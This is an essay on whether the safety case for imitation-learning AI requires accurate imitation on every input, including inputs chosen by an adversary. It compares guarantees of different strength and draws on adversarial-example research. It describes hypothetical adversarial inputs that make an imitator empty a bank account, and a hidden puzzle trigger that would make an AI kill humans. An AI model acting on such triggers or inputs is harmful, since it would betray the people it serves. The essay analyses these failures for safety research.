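# Must the human-level ceiling on AI imitators hold for every possible input?

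## The human-level ceiling argument and the inputs it does not specify

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of someone else acting. Engineers applied it to a self-driving vehicle in 1988 and to helicopter flight in 2004, as Foster, Block and Misra recount in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). The first stage of training a large language model is also a form of imitation learning, in which the model learns to continue a human text the way a human would.

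In discussions of AI risk, imitation learning is often regarded as relatively safe. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, pushes a system towards whatever earns a high score, including methods that no human would think of or be willing to use. A system that only copies people should do only what people do, and people have not yet wiped themselves out. This reassurance rests on the human-level ceiling, the claim that an imitator's behaviour stays within the range of what humans would do and so is no more capable or dangerous than a human's.

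The claim does not specify which inputs it covers. An input here is everything the system conditions on when it acts, including the prompt, its observations, the messages it receives and its own earlier outputs. A system could imitate people accurately on everything it normally encounters, yet behave quite unlike a person on some string of text that nobody has yet written. This raises the question of whether the safety argument requires accurate imitation on such inputs too.

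### Learning to predict a person's next action

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes the demonstrator and the imitator as policies, which are rules for picking an action given the past interactions with the environment. The demonstrator is the human, or group of humans, whose behaviour the imitator has to reproduce. The imitator is a system trained only to predict what the demonstrator would do next, with no reward training.

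Suppose a company wants to copy one of its staff, a careful office worker who answers messages and does her work on a computer. For some years it records her screen, her keystrokes and her mouse. The recording breaks up into a very long list of pairs: a situation (what was on the screen, what had come in, what she had already done) and the action she took in it. *OpenCUA* (2025), an open project for building agents that operate computers, uses much the same format. Its agent receives an instruction and a screenshot and has to estimate

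P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ),

the probability of each possible keyboard or mouse action aᵢ, given the instruction I and the run of earlier screens s and actions a. To act, an imitator draws an action from these probabilities, carries it out, looks at the new screen and starts again.

The usual measure of error in training is the log loss. For each recorded pair, this is minus the logarithm of the probability the system gave to the action the person took. In base 2, an action given probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and an action given 1/100 has a loss of about 6.6 bits. The training program goes through the data, shifting the system's parameters slightly to make each recorded action more probable. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the total loss as a sum over demonstrations in which every term penalizes low probability on the expert's action.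 Foster and colleagues call the whole procedure by its standard name, behaviour cloning.

Only recorded situations enter that sum, so the loss contains no direct information about any other situation. Even in recorded situations, the loss is not very sensitive to small probabilities on things the worker would never do. If an otherwise perfect imitator gives one of these acts a probability of one in a thousand in every situation, its loss rises by only about 0.0014 bits per action. At ten thousand actions a day, it would still do something she would never do ten times a day on average.

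More data reduces such errors in familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, even an imitator that reasons well should be uncertain about what the demonstrator would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an ideal Bayesian imitator in a novel setting must give meaningful probability to many actions the demonstrator would never take, because it does not know enough to rule them out.

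*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict what people would do next, using a month of phone use from 20 people, some 360,000 actions. A second language model scored the predictions from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the person actually did, and only 17.1 per cent reached 0.5. This test is stricter than the human-level ceiling, which requires only that the imitator do something the person might have done. In one of the paper's illustrations, the real user flips between a cricket match and a dashboard of machine-learning experiments. A candidate sequence that scored 0.15 has the user browse YouTube, look up Australia's cricket schedule and check for new email, which is an incorrect forecast but still humanlike behaviour.

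### Pure imitators and the models of 2026

Shaikh and colleagues trained their model with a policy-gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning, and rewarded it for predictions that came true, so it is not a pure imitator. It beat a version with ordinary supervised training by 79 per cent. The leading AI models of 2026 all add reinforcement learning to imitation too. Cohen and colleagues described the cutting-edge language models of 2024 as reinforcement learners that a penalty keeps close to a "base policy", and only the base policy is purely predictive.

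Developers train agents that operate computers in the same way. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), they often begin with behaviour cloning on human or scripted demonstrations. This works for short sequences of actions, but small errors compound, and long tasks require the agent to check its work and recover from mistakes, which cloned agents do badly. Developers therefore add a reward for finishing the task.

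That second stage changes the target from what the person would probably do to what scores well. Current models therefore provide only indirect evidence about pure imitators, and that evidence can mislead in either direction. When a deployed model does something no human would do, the cause may be either poor imitation or the reward training. A deployed model may also resist a trick because of training that a pure imitator never had.

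Perhaps the closest thing to the office-worker imitator is Standard Intelligence's FDM-1. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes how the company trained it on part of a collection of 11 million hours of screen recordings, and the company wants it to become a "coworker" for design, finance and engineering. However, the company used another model to infer from the video which actions people had taken, so FDM-1 copies people's actions as that model inferred them.

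### The argument in premises

The clearest statement of the case for imitators comes from Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, an article in AI Magazine by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Google DeepMind. Their simple argument takes up a few sentences. In premises it runs:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
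2. A system that gained such control and then caused or allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
3. An advanced imitator will likely imitate humans well.
4. So an advanced imitator would very likely not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction.

Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as a way to shift the burden of proof, not as a proof. They argue that training aims for a safe target, indistinguishability from humans, so anyone who predicts catastrophe must explain carefully how that goes wrong. They spend most of the article answering six such explanations. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible, and they want regulators to treat the two differently.

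Others rely more on the idea. The forum post *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* proposes building a faithful simulation of a human and running it ever faster as technology advances, which would give "justified trust in an effectively superhuman alignment researcher". A gap in the argument would matter more for a plan like that than for a claim about extinction alone.

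### Three limits under one name

"Human level" can refer to a limit on capability, harm, or kind of behaviour. A limit on capability means that the imitator cannot achieve anything that a human in its position could not. A limit on harm means that it does no more damage than a human in its position would. A limit on the kind of behaviour means that its conduct only has to resemble what people do, including details such as typing errors.

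Training aims at human-like behaviour. The safety argument depends on limits on capability and harm, which are meant to follow from that behaviour. Resemblance to people has little value in itself, since people commit fraud. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that a language model learns to predict every type of person in its training text, and that a given context may lead it to imitate one who is far from benevolent. Conversely, an imitator that printed gibberish whenever it was confused would behave unlike a human but do little harm.

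A limit on harm alone is not enough, for a reason a commenter called Matthew gave in a reply to the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He objected that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to, which is no evidence about what people would do if they could. He thinks imitators are probably safe, but because they will be weak and not because human motives are so trustworthy. His objection is good because the historical record covers only harm done at human strength, so it stops being a guide once the imitator is much stronger than anyone in it. A limit on capability is not enough by itself either. The office worker can empty the company's bank account any afternoon she likes, so the company depends on her not doing it.

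The limit on capability is also the less certain of the two. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states the traditional view that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and reliability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise says there is no reason to expect pure imitation to generalize beyond the level of the people it copies.

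But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model only on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They sampled at low temperature, favouring the moves the model rated most probable, which filtered out individual players' blunders. Sampling this way departs slightly from pure imitation. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that a model can also surpass the experts it learned from by drawing on each one in their own speciality or by combining what they know.

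The chess result also shows that the ceiling depends on what counts as one response. Suppose the players in the data choose the most common move 60 per cent of the time, and the model always chooses it. Each of the model's moves is then well within the human range, but a whole game of them is far outside it. If the players' choices are independent, they make forty such moves in a row less than once in 700 million games.

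Speed and numbers raise a similar problem. An imitator can run as a million copies, faster than any person and with search tools attached. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists these among the reasons why imitation need not cap capability at the human level. Advocates of imitation also want speed and copies, because they would be useful. An imitator can have all these advantages even if it gives only responses that the demonstrator would have given. So a guarantee about individual inputs, however strong, cannot fully establish the capability ceiling, though the safety argument can hardly do without such a guarantee.

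### Three messages and two readings

Suppose a supplier writes to the office-worker imitator to ask when the company will pay an invoice. The human worker might look up the date and reply, pass the question to a colleague, or leave it until after lunch. These responses are all in the human range for that input, which is everything the demonstrator would do with more than some stated, negligible probability. The recording contains thousands of such messages, and the imitator responds in one of the usual ways.

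Then a pipe bursts, and the building manager writes to every address he can find to ask who can authorize an emergency electrician tonight. Nothing like this appears in the recording, but it is still a natural input, one that arises without anyone or anything selecting it for its effect on the imitator. The worker would respond in some definite way (most likely by ringing her boss), and the imitator has to work out that response by generalizing from other messages.

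The last message comes from a thief who has obtained a copy of the imitator. He tried a hundred thousand variants of an invoice on the copy and chose the one that makes it open the banking page and pay out the balance. To a person, this chosen input looks like a corrupted file, and the worker would delete it. Her range of responses is as clear here as it was for the supplier's question, and the imitator's response is far outside it. But if an ordinary con, such as a forged letter from the chief executive, would have fooled her too, an imitator that falls for it has not broken the ceiling, because it was only supposed to be as careful as she is.

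An imitator that fails on one message in a billion would, at a thousand ordinary messages a day, fail about once in 2,700 years. On any average it imitates humans very well, but it imitates them very badly on the message that triggers the failure, and somebody who knows that message can send it tomorrow. The Cohen and Hutter argument works only if a system can't be both a good imitator on average and a bad one on a particular input. Its second premise, that taking over the world would be a poor imitation, concerns what the system does on a particular occasion. Its third premise concerns imitation in general and has no phrase such as "on most inputs" or "on every input" to connect it to the second.

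The argument could be completed with the claim that, on ordinary inputs, the imitator almost always responds as the demonstrator might. It could also be completed with the much stronger claim that the imitator responds this way to every input, however improbable and whoever wrote it. The weaker claim supports confidence in the imitator only while its inputs remain ordinary, so the stronger claim is needed for the same confidence when an adversary writes them.

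Cohen and Hutter do not choose between them. They describe a network that learns from "historical contexts" and then predicts human actions "in arbitrary contexts", which is a broad term. An earlier forum proposal, *Just Imitate Humans?*, suggested putting a group of people in a house with a computer, recording their keystrokes, learning their joint policy and freezing it. A commenter asked how close the result would be to a real human "across various kinds of inputs". The proposer answered that it would act with approximately the same probabilities as the humans. Earlier in the thread, in a dispute about how much detail the system would need, the proposer had said that it "only has to model humans in the scenarios they will actually be in".

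That remark fits the weaker phrase, and so does the way imitators learn. Foster and colleagues define the error of behaviour cloning as the rate at which the imitator departs from the expert in situations that the expert's own conduct leads to. From a low error rate of this sort, we can infer a lot about how the imitator will handle the supplier's invoice, less about the burst pipe, and almost nothing about the thief's message, which would never have reached the worker's desk if the thief had not built it for the machine. Other cases fall between ordinary mail and every possible message because someone has selected the inputs, but only within limits. For these, it is possible to measure how much selection can occur before a given guarantee fails.

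## Guarantees of different strength, from the average input to every input

To calculate how much selection of inputs a guarantee can withstand, let u(x) be the probability that the imitator's response to an input x falls outside the human range. It is close to 0 for the supplier's question about the invoice and close to 1 for the thief's message. This probability reflects only the randomness in how the imitator samples its response. We call whoever or whatever determines x the input supplier.

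Let P be the distribution of natural inputs, which for the office-worker imitator are the messages and screens of an ordinary working life. Suppose that the average of u over P is e = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Two very different imitators could have this average. Imitator A fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on every input. Imitator B always pays out the company's balance on one particular billionth of natural inputs and never fails on the rest. A guarantee for chosen inputs has to distinguish A from B.

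| Guarantee | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| Average-case | The average of u(x) over P is at most e. |
| Most-inputs | u(x) is below a threshold t for all but a share s of natural inputs. |
| Bounded-selection | The average of u(x) stays below a stated bound for every input distribution that makes no input more than 2ᵏ times as likely as P does. |
| Limited-search | A searcher with a stated budget has only a small chance of finding an input on which u(x) is t or more. |
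| Worst-case | u(x) is at most e for every x. |

The table runs roughly from weak to strong.

### The average, and what follows from it

If the imitator has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on each natural input, the chance of at least one failure in a billion inputs is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹), or about 63 per cent. A million copies that each handle a thousand messages a day receive that many inputs daily. The calculation treats the inputs as independent, although in a long run an early error can change later inputs.

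Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a failure would be. A bank could tolerate one wrong payment a day across a million offices, but a 63 per cent daily chance of something irreversible would be unacceptable to anyone.

Copies also make the difference between A and B visible. Suppose a software vendor sends the same notice to all million copies. With imitator A, the chance that any copy fails is about one in a thousand. With imitator B, either no copy fails or a million companies lose their money in the same minute. The expected number of failures is the same for both.

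The average also limits how many bad inputs there can be. If a share s of natural inputs have a failure probability of t or more, those inputs alone contribute at least s × t to the average, and the other inputs cannot contribute less than zero. Therefore s × t ≤ e, and

s ≤ e / t.

This is Markov's inequality. With e = 10⁻⁹, at most one natural input in a million has a failure probability of 1/1,000 or more, and at most two in a billion have a failure probability of 1/2 or more. Conversely, if u is below t on all but a share s of inputs, its average is at most t + s. The most-inputs guarantee is therefore nearly equivalent to the average-case guarantee, but it makes clear that there may be a small set of inputs on which u can take any value. It doesn't identify those inputs.

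### Selection measured in bits

Now suppose that something other than chance has a hand in the inputs, so that they come from a distribution Q instead of P. If Q makes no input more than 2ᵏ times as likely as P does, then the average of u under Q is

Σ Q(x) u(x) ≤ Σ 2ᵏ P(x) u(x) = 2ᵏ × (average of u under P) ≤ 2ᵏ e.

Here k is the number of bits of selection, and each bit doubles the bound. Ten bits raise it from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁶, and twenty bits raise it to about 10⁻³. At twenty-nine bits the bound is 0.54. At thirty bits it exceeds 1, so it no longer constrains the probability.

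For imitator B this bound is exact. An input supplier who makes B's failing inputs 2ᵏ times as likely makes B fail 2ᵏ times as often, until at thirty bits it fails every time. For imitator A the bound is far too high, because A's failure rate stays at 10⁻⁹ under every Q. Anyone who knows only the average has to allow for an imitator like B. To be sure of a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ after twenty bits of selection, they would need an average failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁵ on natural inputs, or to know more about how the failures are spread.

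Bits of selection measure how unusual the inputs have become, not how much effort went into finding them. The thief tried a hundred thousand variants of an invoice. If he had drawn them at random from natural mail and kept the best one, he would have applied at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits, and the bound would still be around one in ten thousand. But the message he chose looks like a corrupted file. Suppose such a string appears in natural mail with probability 10⁻³⁰. Sending it on purpose then amounts to about 100 bits of selection, however easy it was to find, and the average-case guarantee does not limit what happens.

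### An interrogator who picks the questions

Another kind of guarantee limits how much effort the searcher can spend, instead of how unusual the inputs can be. Its best-known form is the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator puts written questions to a human and a machine and tries to work out which is which. The interrogator can ask anything, and can base each question on earlier answers, but has limited time and ingenuity.

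Cohen and Hutter rely on the imitator being indistinguishable from humans, but whether it is depends on who is judging. A judge who reads a thousand exchanges from an ordinary week tests the average-case guarantee, and has at most a one in a million chance of seeing an inhuman response, whether the system is A or B. An interrogator who writes the questions tests the limited-search guarantee. An interrogator who has a copy of the imitator and a computer to search it with applies a much harder test than the one Turing had in mind.

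A guarantee that covers only the inputs a limited search can find still allows a hidden trap. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of personal notes, describes an AI with a hidden instruction to kill all humans if it reads a solution to a certain logic puzzle. If the puzzle is hard enough, no practical search will find the solution. According to the notes, even someone who cannot solve the puzzle can fairly object to such an AI. An office-worker imitator with a trap like this could meet the limited-search guarantee and fail the worst-case one. The thief could not trigger the trap, but anyone who had built the puzzle around a solution they already knew could.

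The same example shows why the guarantees can be ordered only roughly. Sending the solution might take just forty bits of selection, if natural mail contains it by accident once in a trillion messages. A bounded-selection guarantee at forty bits would then cover that message, but a limited-search guarantee would not. In other cases, a search with a modest budget can go far beyond forty bits by using the imitator's internal workings as a guide.

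The worst-case guarantee closes these gaps. Imitator A meets it with e = 10⁻⁹, so the thief gains nothing by choosing his words. He can still gain by repetition, since a billion messages give him a 63 per cent chance that at least one works. A bound that holds for every input therefore still allows failures, and e has to be small enough that a failure remains unlikely over all the attempts anyone can make.

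### What training loss certifies

Developers observe the log loss, not u(x), but they can work out exactly what a low loss implies about u.

For a given input, write p(a) for the probability that the demonstrator gives response a, and q(a) for the imitator's probability. The expected log loss is then

Σ p(a) ln(1/q(a)) = Σ p(a) ln(1/p(a)) + Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)).

The first term on the right is the demonstrator's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the human is and is the same for every imitator. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator. It is zero when their probabilities agree and positive otherwise, so it is the excess loss due to the imitator's mismatch with the demonstrator. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

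The standard way to get from this divergence to probabilities of behaviour goes through the total variation distance. That is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any one set of responses. Pinsker's inequality states that

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2).

If the set of responses is everything outside the human range, the demonstrator's response falls in it with some negligible probability η, so u(x) is at most η + √(KL/2). The average of the square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so over natural inputs the average of u is at most η + √(average excess loss / 2). With an excess loss of 0.02 nats per action, this bound guarantees only that the imitator leaves the human range at most about 10 per cent of the time. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ with the same bound would require an excess loss of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ nats.

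Pinsker's inequality gives a loose bound here because it has to cover every way in which two distributions can differ. A better bound is available if the demonstrator never leaves the range (η = 0). An imitator that puts probability u outside the range has only 1 − u left for the things the human does. However well it divides this up, its excess loss is at least −ln(1 − u) nats, which is never less than u. The average of u is therefore at most the average excess loss. An excess of 0.02 nats guarantees a failure rate of at most 2 per cent, but less than six bits of selection would make that guarantee empty.

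The same formula also implies that very rare inhuman behavior can't, in practice, be detected from the loss. An otherwise perfect imitator that does something inhuman with probability 10⁻⁹ has an excess loss of −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹), or about 10⁻⁹ nats. If the loss on single actions varies by about one nat, the average over n actions is uncertain by about 1/√n nats, so reducing the uncertainty to 10⁻⁹ nats takes 10¹⁸ recorded actions. At ten thousand actions a day, the office worker would need about 270 billion years to supply them. Even then, the measurement would give only the total loss. Working out how much of it was excess would require knowing the worker's entropy to nine decimal places, which nobody does.

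A test set of a million natural inputs has only a one in a thousand chance of containing an input on which imitator B fails. If it contains none, B's measured loss is the same as a perfect imitator's. A single failing input would stand out clearly, because log loss heavily penalizes an imitator that gives almost no probability to what the human did.

Cohen and colleagues also point out, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, that the divergence between a demonstrator and an imitator can be tiny in one direction and infinite in the other. If the demonstrator never takes a certain action and the imitator takes it with probability ε/2, for an arbitrarily small ε, then the divergence from demonstrator to imitator is less than ε, but the divergence from imitator to demonstrator is infinite because the imitator sometimes does what the demonstrator never does. The second divergence is the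 one that matters for safety, but they write that imitation training can typically be expected only to make the first one small.

Low loss is therefore evidence for an average-case guarantee, and in practice the bound it supports is much weaker than 10⁻⁹. For chosen inputs, low loss supports only that bound multiplied by 2ᵏ.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Real training can produce systems more like B, with failures that a search can find, and not only systems more like A, with failures either absent or too thinly spread for any search to collect. An old experiment with a very simple task shows this. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known by its first title, *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained neural networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a space of 500 dimensions. The inner sphere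 had radius 1 and the outer one radius 1.3. We can think of this as imitating a demonstrator who always names the right sphere. Because the demonstrator is fully predictable, all of the loss is excess loss.

The first network saw 50 million different points in training. The researchers then tested it on 10 million random points from each sphere and found no errors. Finding no errors in 20 million samples rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. But the network's loss on fresh data was below 10⁻⁹, and if we accept that figure, the network is very near the running example of e = 10⁻⁹.

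Next, they searched for errors with a program that started from a random point, repeatedly moved it in the direction that most increased the network's loss, and put it back on its sphere after each step. The search found misclassified points, each of which lay exactly on one of the spheres and was as likely to come up in the test as any other point. On average, the nearest error the search found was 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In one flat slice through the space, the network misclassified every point of the outer sphere that lay in the slice.

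So a chosen input can look normal. A filter for odd-looking messages might have stopped the thief, but it could not catch a point on the sphere.

A second network shows how errors can be rare yet easy to reach. Its boundary between the classes was always an ellipsoid, with one coefficient for each of the 500 axes, and it classified every point correctly if and only if all the coefficients fell between about 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned a perfect boundary. With a million examples, it again made no errors on 20 million random points, but at least 325 of the 500 coefficients were outside that range. (The paper's text and a caption give different figures, and this is the lower one.) A random point has a little of its length along every axis, so the network adds up hundreds of small terms, and the mistakes in the coefficients average out. They don't average out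 for a point that lies along a single axis with a wrong coefficient, so the network can misclassify it.

Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate of this network at 10⁻¹¹ in one place and 10⁻²⁰ in another. Even at the higher rate, someone who reliably supplies inputs that cause errors has applied more than 36 bits of selection. Yet anyone who can read the network's coefficients can immediately write down an input on which it fails. Even a very strong average-case guarantee would therefore give no protection against someone with access to the network.

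This relies on geometry found only in spaces of many dimensions. With any point on the inner sphere as the north pole, a random point's height above the equator roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045, so nearly the whole sphere lies in a thin band around the equator. If all the errors sit in a cap around the pole that covers a billionth of the sphere, the cap begins six standard deviations, or about 0.27, above the equator. A typical point is therefore about 0.27 away from an error. By comparison, two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes.

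Arranging the same quantity of errors in a shape other than a cap would not move them further, on average, from a random point. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality, which *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) also applies to these spheres. Under this inequality, a cap has the fewest points within a given distance of it of all sets of the same size. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that on this task, the only way to push errors substantially further away is to have far fewer of them.

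Training on average loss did not reliably help with that, and in one further run it removed a worst-case guarantee that the second network already had. The researchers started this network from coefficients that were all correct, so it made no errors on any input. It was not yet fully confident in its answers, so more training could still lower the average loss, and it did. But the loss on the worst inputs rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again.

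The experiment shows that a system with a tiny average error can still have findable errors. It does not show that all learned systems, including imitators of people, have them. The search found none when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, though it might have missed some. The method in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* classifies the same spheres robustly by comparing distances between points, which are larger on the outer sphere. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* remarks that a human would not need a million examples to notice that every point has a length of exactly 1 or 1.3. A system that learned this exact rule would have no errors to find.

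Real data are also less symmetrical than a sphere. For a standard collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1 per cent of the images, with an average distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. They also trained an ordinary network, which made errors on 0.7 per cent of images, with an average distance of 1.3. In that case, the errors were so close because of the training, not because the geometry of the digits required it.

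### Close to the human, or harmless

All five guarantees so far are relative, because they compare the imitator's response to x with what the demonstrator would do on x. An absolute guarantee would be that the response to x is harmless, whatever a human would have done. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines catastrophe in absolute terms, with no reference to people. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that receives a project description and suggests an action. The paper calls a behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur, and an input catastrophic if it leads to such behaviour.

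Either guarantee can hold without the other. An imitator that falls for the forged letter breaks only the absolute guarantee, and one that prints gibberish breaks only the relative one. Getting from the relative guarantee to the absolute one requires a further premise, that every response in the human range for x is harmless. The probability of harm on x is then at most u(x). Without that premise, a small u(x) shows only that the imitator is unlikely to give a response outside the human range.

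To guarantee anything about harm, the relative comparison has to cover how often the imitator does things as well as which things it does. Suppose the worker would pay a forged invoice one time in a hundred. An imitator that pays it every time stays within the human range, so u(x) = 0, but it loses a hundred times as much money.

Total variation is a poor guide for this because it treats a rise from 1 per cent to 2 per cent much like a rise from 10⁻⁹ to 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues argue in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that the second should worry us far more. They point out that in a world largely run by humans, people keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1 per cent, so an event that a demonstrator makes extremely unlikely may be extremely bad.

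They therefore prove a relative guarantee of another form. If an event would be unlikely enough with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it remains unlikely with their imitator acting instead. This theoretical imitator keeps a set of leading models of the demonstrator, gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, and hands over to the demonstrator with whatever probability is left. The theorem does not require inputs to come from any particular distribution, but it assumes that the environment treats imitator and demonstrator alike and that the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator started with. It covers only the cases in which the true model stays in the leading set, which are the great majority if the designers choose the cut-off well.

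The bound is numerically very weak, because it shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of the event's probability. Suppose there are ten possible actions, the imitator began with a 10 per cent belief in the correct model, and the cut-off for a leading model is 1/1,000. The bound on a single step then drops below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability less than about 10⁻⁵⁹⁰⁰. For an event with probability 10⁻⁹, it rules nothing out. The theorem shows that a guarantee of this form is possible without assuming natural inputs, but it gives no usable figure for the office worker.

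An absolute guarantee for every input may be impossible even in principle. The forum post *learning with catastrophes* assumes that some policies never lead to catastrophe "no matter what nature does", an assumption one commenter called somewhat strong. If every available response to some situation ends in disaster, no system or human can meet the absolute standard. A perfect copy of the worker would still meet the relative standard on every input, including those on which she would fail. The human-level ceiling is a relative claim, so its defenders have to show only that the imitator does no worse than she would in the same position.

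## The argument that every input must be covered

The experiment with spheres showed that a system can have a tiny average error and still make mistakes that a search can find. Some people conclude that an imitator is safe only with a worst-case guarantee. In premises, their argument runs:

1. A learned imitation departs from the human on at least one input.
2. Someone or something will find such an input and give it to the imitator.
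3. One such failure is enough for a catastrophe.
4. The human would have been safe on that input.

If all four hold, the imitator is more dangerous than the human it copies, however rarely it fails on natural inputs.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris lists six reasons for assuming the worst. An opponent may be optimizing against you. An indifferent process may be selecting from options that are mostly bad. You may want a solution general enough to work under any assumptions, or you may think your work matters most if things are going badly. A plan may fail if any one of many unlikely things goes wrong. Finally, people tend to plan too optimistically. Shlegeris thinks researchers often confuse these reasons, although each calls for a different answer to someone who finds a scenario far-fetched.

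### Whether a learned imitation must depart from the human

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described where he thought he disagreed with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Zack Davis quotes their exchange in his 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky expected any system that learns human-like thinking by gradient descent, the usual training method, to have "weird squiggles". These are inputs that look typical of the training data but make the system behave in ways its designers did not intend. He thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them.

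Christiano replied that classifying every slightly altered version of a natural image correctly probably takes a larger network, and hence more data, than classifying most of them correctly. With enough of both, he expected success from adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs on which the system fails and then train it on those inputs. He also gave more than a one in three chance that AI alignment as a whole is the kind of task whose solutions keep working as AI grows, and he took Yudkowsky to be more than 90 per cent sure that it isn't.

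Much of the evidence on this question comes from image classifiers, which we can think of as imitating a person who names what is in a picture. An attacker can search for their errors much as Gilmer and colleagues did on the spheres, using the same calculation used to train the networks but changing the pixels instead of the parameters. A change too small for a person to notice can make the network give a nonsensical answer with complete confidence.

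Davis points out that a picture built to fool one network often fools others, and even gets the same wrong answer from them. This suggests that the errors aren't just the result of sloppy learning, like bugs in an untested part of a program, because programs written separately would be unlikely to share a bug. He describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that suggests another explanation. In a simplified version, we alter pictures of birds imperceptibly until a network classifies them as bicycles, and label them "bicycle". We do the reverse with pictures of bicycles. A new network trained only on these pictures, all of them mislabelled to human eyes, classifies ordinary birds and bicycles well. It can only have learned this from the invisible alterations, so they must contain patterns that also distinguish birds from bicycles in ordinary photographs.

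If that is right, the network has learned something true about its data, and nothing in the data told it to rely on the patterns that people use. This makes the errors look more curable, because developers can train a network not to rely on patterns that a tiny change can reverse. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, whose work Davis also describes, stated the aim of such training as

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

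Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ stands for the network's parameters, L is the loss, and δ is a change to the pixels no larger than ε. The attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, and the developer looks for parameters that keep the loss low despite that change. Madry and colleagues trained a network this way on handwritten digits. It resisted these attacks until ε reached about 4. By then the changes no longer looked like random noise, because the search was deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. They warned that other attacks, such as those that don't use gradients, might still succeed.

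Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether such changes also fool people. They used an ordinary network and three adversarially trained versions of it, with training budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Each picture was a set of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, and two ordinary pictures were typically about 130 apart. The researchers altered pictures by up to 30, which typically changes each number by about 8 per cent of its full range. Random changes of that size do not affect human judgement. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose which of nine kinds of animal they had seen.

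Alterations designed against the ordinary network had almost no effect on these people. With alterations designed against the network trained at a budget of 3, they failed to name the original animal about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance.

Adversarial training had therefore moved many, but not all, of the network's errors to pictures that people also get wrong. Pictures typically had to be altered about twice as much before people made as many mistakes as a network of the same kind. Some pictures altered by an amount between those two levels must then change the network's answer but not a person's, as the premise claims.

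Davis, who describes himself as inexpert, took the result as a clue that developers may be able to remove the squiggles. One reader of his essay objected that adversarial training requires a list of the attacks to defend against and the right answer to each, which nobody can supply for an AI that might receive any input. Developers can assume that a small change to a picture doesn't change the right answer. But changing one digit of an account number in the office worker's mail can change what she would do.

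More recent work has looked at whether larger models make fewer such errors. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks on vision models falls by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. But these were attacks such as random perturbations, masks and image corruptions. They test how a model performs on unusual pictures, which are more like the message about the burst pipe than the one from the thief.

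Increasing model size has helped less against attackers who search for inputs that make a model fail. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that, without explicit safety training, larger language models are not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, doubling both sides' computing still helped attackers more than defenders at every model size, although the trend might favour defenders in the long run. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) estimated the computing needed to cut a strong attack's success rate to 10 per cent on one spam-detection task. It fell from about 0.3 per cent of pretraining computing for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest. These are small amounts, but a 10 per cent success rate is far from a guarantee for every input. When the researchers trained against a weaker attack, no model reached even that target.

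Giving a model more compute when it answers has a similar limitation. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that the extra compute can improve results on ordinary inputs without improving them on adversarial ones, though it can help a lot with the latter if training has prepared the model to apply its security rules as it works.

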